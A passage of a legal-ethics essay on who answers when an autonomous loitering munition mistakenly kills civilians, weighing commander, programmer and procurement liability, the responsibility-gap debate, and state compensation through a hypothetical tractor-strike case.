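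The requirement of effective control causes another difficulty. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander's control is open to question if she cannot communicate with the weapon. An officer who launched into the jammed half of the valley might therefore have a better defence than one who kept her radio link. They also say that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where she has no control over it. But that concerns what she should have known, and a court that found she had no effective control would acquit her without considering what she should have known.

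The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses the doctrine to work out what control a commander needs. She must at least understand the weapon, be able to limit where and when it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected. If her superiors gave her false information about its reliability, Miller expects that someone will usually still be held accountable. They may be disciplined for failing to train her properly, or she may be liable because she should have known better. Under this approach, an inquiry into Berg's launch would also examine the headquarters that sent her two lines.

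Miller accepts that nobody is liable for a failure that nobody could have foreseen, and compares it to an unexpected fault in a satellite-guided bomb. After such a failure, the commander has a duty to investigate. He thinks she could be criminally liable if she keeps using the weapon without finding out what went wrong. Opaque software may prevent investigators from finding the cause, and he expects that commanders would then have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

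In Miller's view, an unintended action is unforeseeable only the first time. This is right when the munition repeats the same mistake, such as attacking tractors. If it attacks a tractor in May, a crane in June and a hay baler in July, each mistake is partly new, and someone has to judge whether the commander should have foreseen the third from the first. Even if she should have, her failure to investigate does not by itself make the next honest mistake a war crime under Article 30.

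### The engineer and the official

The official who chose the 0.80 threshold and the engineers who trained the software had months to study the test results that Berg never received.

Heller argues that others can be guilty when the commander is not. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

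The officer committed no crime, so it is unclear whose crime the programmer aided. The Rome Statute also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. This might apply to an engineer who hid the tractor results so that an unsuspecting officer would use the munition near farms, but it would not apply to one who reported them honestly to an office that then lost them. An engineer who hid them to save a contract, for example, may have known only that someone could launch the munition over farmland, and Article 30 requires more than that.

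At present, command responsibility rarely applies to the people who program, develop, manufacture or authorise an autonomous weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias would include a programmer only in very exceptional circumstances, when the programmer makes the final programming decisions and in effect shares control of the weapon with the commander. They exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use, because none of them controls it during the operation.

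Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, would move the focus of command responsibility from the field commander to the official who approved the weapon, which he calls "procurement responsibility". If a weapon causes a violation of the law and the approval process was objectively inadequate to prevent it, the approving official would be responsible. Corn reasons that commanders influence soldiers through training, orders and discipline, but have almost no influence over how a finished autonomous weapon will assess targets. Officials who knew they would answer for foreseeable failures would be more cautious about approving one.

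Corn admits that existing doctrine does not support this, because a procurement official is rarely in command of anyone. Calling the official a civilian superior would not help either. For civilians, Article 28 requires actual knowledge or conscious disregard of information that clearly indicated crimes, so an official who never opened the test report would escape liability.

Corn's proposal puts responsibility on people who had the time and expertise to prevent the error, which is an advantage over blaming the patrol leader who has two minutes. But Corn underestimates the commander's part when the weapon is a loitering munition. He has in mind weapons that reproduce human reasoning, whereas much of the risk from this munition depends on where and when somebody launches it. The official could not have known that the harvest had begun, but he should answer for choosing 0.80 without good reason,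 or for failing to pass on the tractor results and the assumptions behind the setting. Berg should still answer for not asking, since both can be responsible.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that such cases leave a gap in which civilians die and nobody is responsible. Heller quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who considers it unethical to use such systems in war unless somebody can be held responsible for what they do. Human Rights Watch has argued that the gap exists for both the weapon's users and their commanders. Critics point to the problem of "many hands", in which the commander can blame the testers, who can blame the official, who can blame the engineers. They also argue that a weapon in a changing environment will sometimes do something that none of these people expected.

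Heller replies that the critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that human soldiers do not meet. Nobody commits a war crime when a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, or when unexpected wind carries a bomb into a village. He argues that this gap in responsibility is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they will make unaccountable errors more often than soldiers do.

Heller also thinks that involving more people can make it easier to hold someone responsible, because each additional person may have known about the danger. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Orić* case that prosecutors need not name the subordinates who committed a crime if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the accused's control. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create an additional gap in commanders' responsibility only when somebody committed a crime, nobody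 can identify that person, and the person's group belongs to no chain of command.

This reply works well when one person knew enough, like the programmer in the police example, but less well when several people each knew a part. The testers knew the munition attacks tractors but not that anyone would use it in this valley. Berg knew there were tractors in the valley but not that the munition attacks them. Together they knew it would probably kill a farmer, but a criminal court cannot convict any of them on the basis of their combined knowledge. This can happen with other weapons, but an autonomous weapon makes it more likely by dividing the decision between people who may never meet.

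Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reject the comparison Heller relies on. Heller treats an autonomous weapon as an instrument of the people who program and use it. Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming a system when nobody can know exactly what it will do is the same as deciding to kill at that moment. They argue that the laws of war presuppose a person who understands what killing means and can take responsibility for it in a broad sense. A soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still has that understanding.

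Schwarz and Renic also object that Heller compares real soldiers with an idealised machine. Some of his evidence that machines recognise objects well came from companies that sell recognition software. One firm claimed 94.78% accuracy, and another nearly 95% in a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will eventually behave better than soldiers an article of faith.

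The second objection weakens Heller's reply more. If the size of the gap depends on how often weapons and soldiers make mistakes, he needs error rates from conditions like those of war, and a figure from a shopping mall is almost no evidence of how often mistakes happen with tractors in the rain. But the critics don't have such rates either, so nobody can yet say whether autonomous weapons leave a larger gap than soldiers do.

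The first objection is about moral responsibility, and accepting it would not give a court anyone new to convict. It is also less convincing against a commander like Costa, who thought carefully about whom her munition might kill and accepted responsibility for launching it. If she acted reasonably and nobody else failed, it is right that there is no culprit. But neither side in this debate offers anything to the farmer's widow, who lost her husband and son.

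### Compensation from the state

A state can owe compensation even if none of its officers committed a crime. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a warring party that violates the Protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. A 1907 treaty that binds the United States contains almost the same rule.

Holding the state responsible helps when several people or offices contributed to a failure. The testers, the procurement office and Berg's brigade all belong to the same state, so it makes little difference which of them failed to pass on the tractor results or ask for them. The state is responsible if it did not take feasible precautions, and nobody has to prove that Berg knew anything.

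In practice, the claim usually belongs to the victim's government. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm that included deaths and injuries in its war there. If a widow sues the foreign state in her own country's courts, that state is usually immune. The same court upheld this immunity in 2012, after Italian courts had awarded damages against Germany for wartime atrocities.

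In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed another form of state liability, under which a state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapons did even if nobody proved that a particular person was at fault. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, and Crootof defines war torts as serious violations of the law of armed conflict that make a state responsible. She compares autonomous weapons to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which encouraged the growth of modern tort law.

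| Route | What somebody has to prove | What the farmer's widow might get |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | That one person had the required state of mind | A public finding of guilt, and perhaps reparations from the person convicted |
| Military discipline | That an officer neglected her duty | An explanation, if the army publishes one |
| State responsibility | That the state violated the law of armed conflict | Compensation, if her government pursues the claim and passes the money on |
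| Crootof's war torts | That the state's autonomous weapon caused a serious violation | Compensation without proof of individual fault |

Under Crootof's proposal, Costa's state would owe the widow compensation only if a reasonable mistake counts as a violation. To ensure she is paid, states would have to agree to pay for every false engagement, however careful the commander had been. A good argument for this is that the state gains the military advantage of the munition, while the farmer's family otherwise bears the harm from its errors. A state that had to pay for each tractor hit by mistake would also have a reason to choose a stricter threshold.

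But if states had to pay only for mistakes by autonomous weapons, a commander might choose artillery that killed more farmers because her government would owe nothing for their deaths. States should therefore have to pay for mistaken attacks with other weapons too, though they would be even less willing to accept that rule. A government might also settle a claim instead of finding out what happened and who knew about the tractors, and the next commander would then receive the same two-line briefing.
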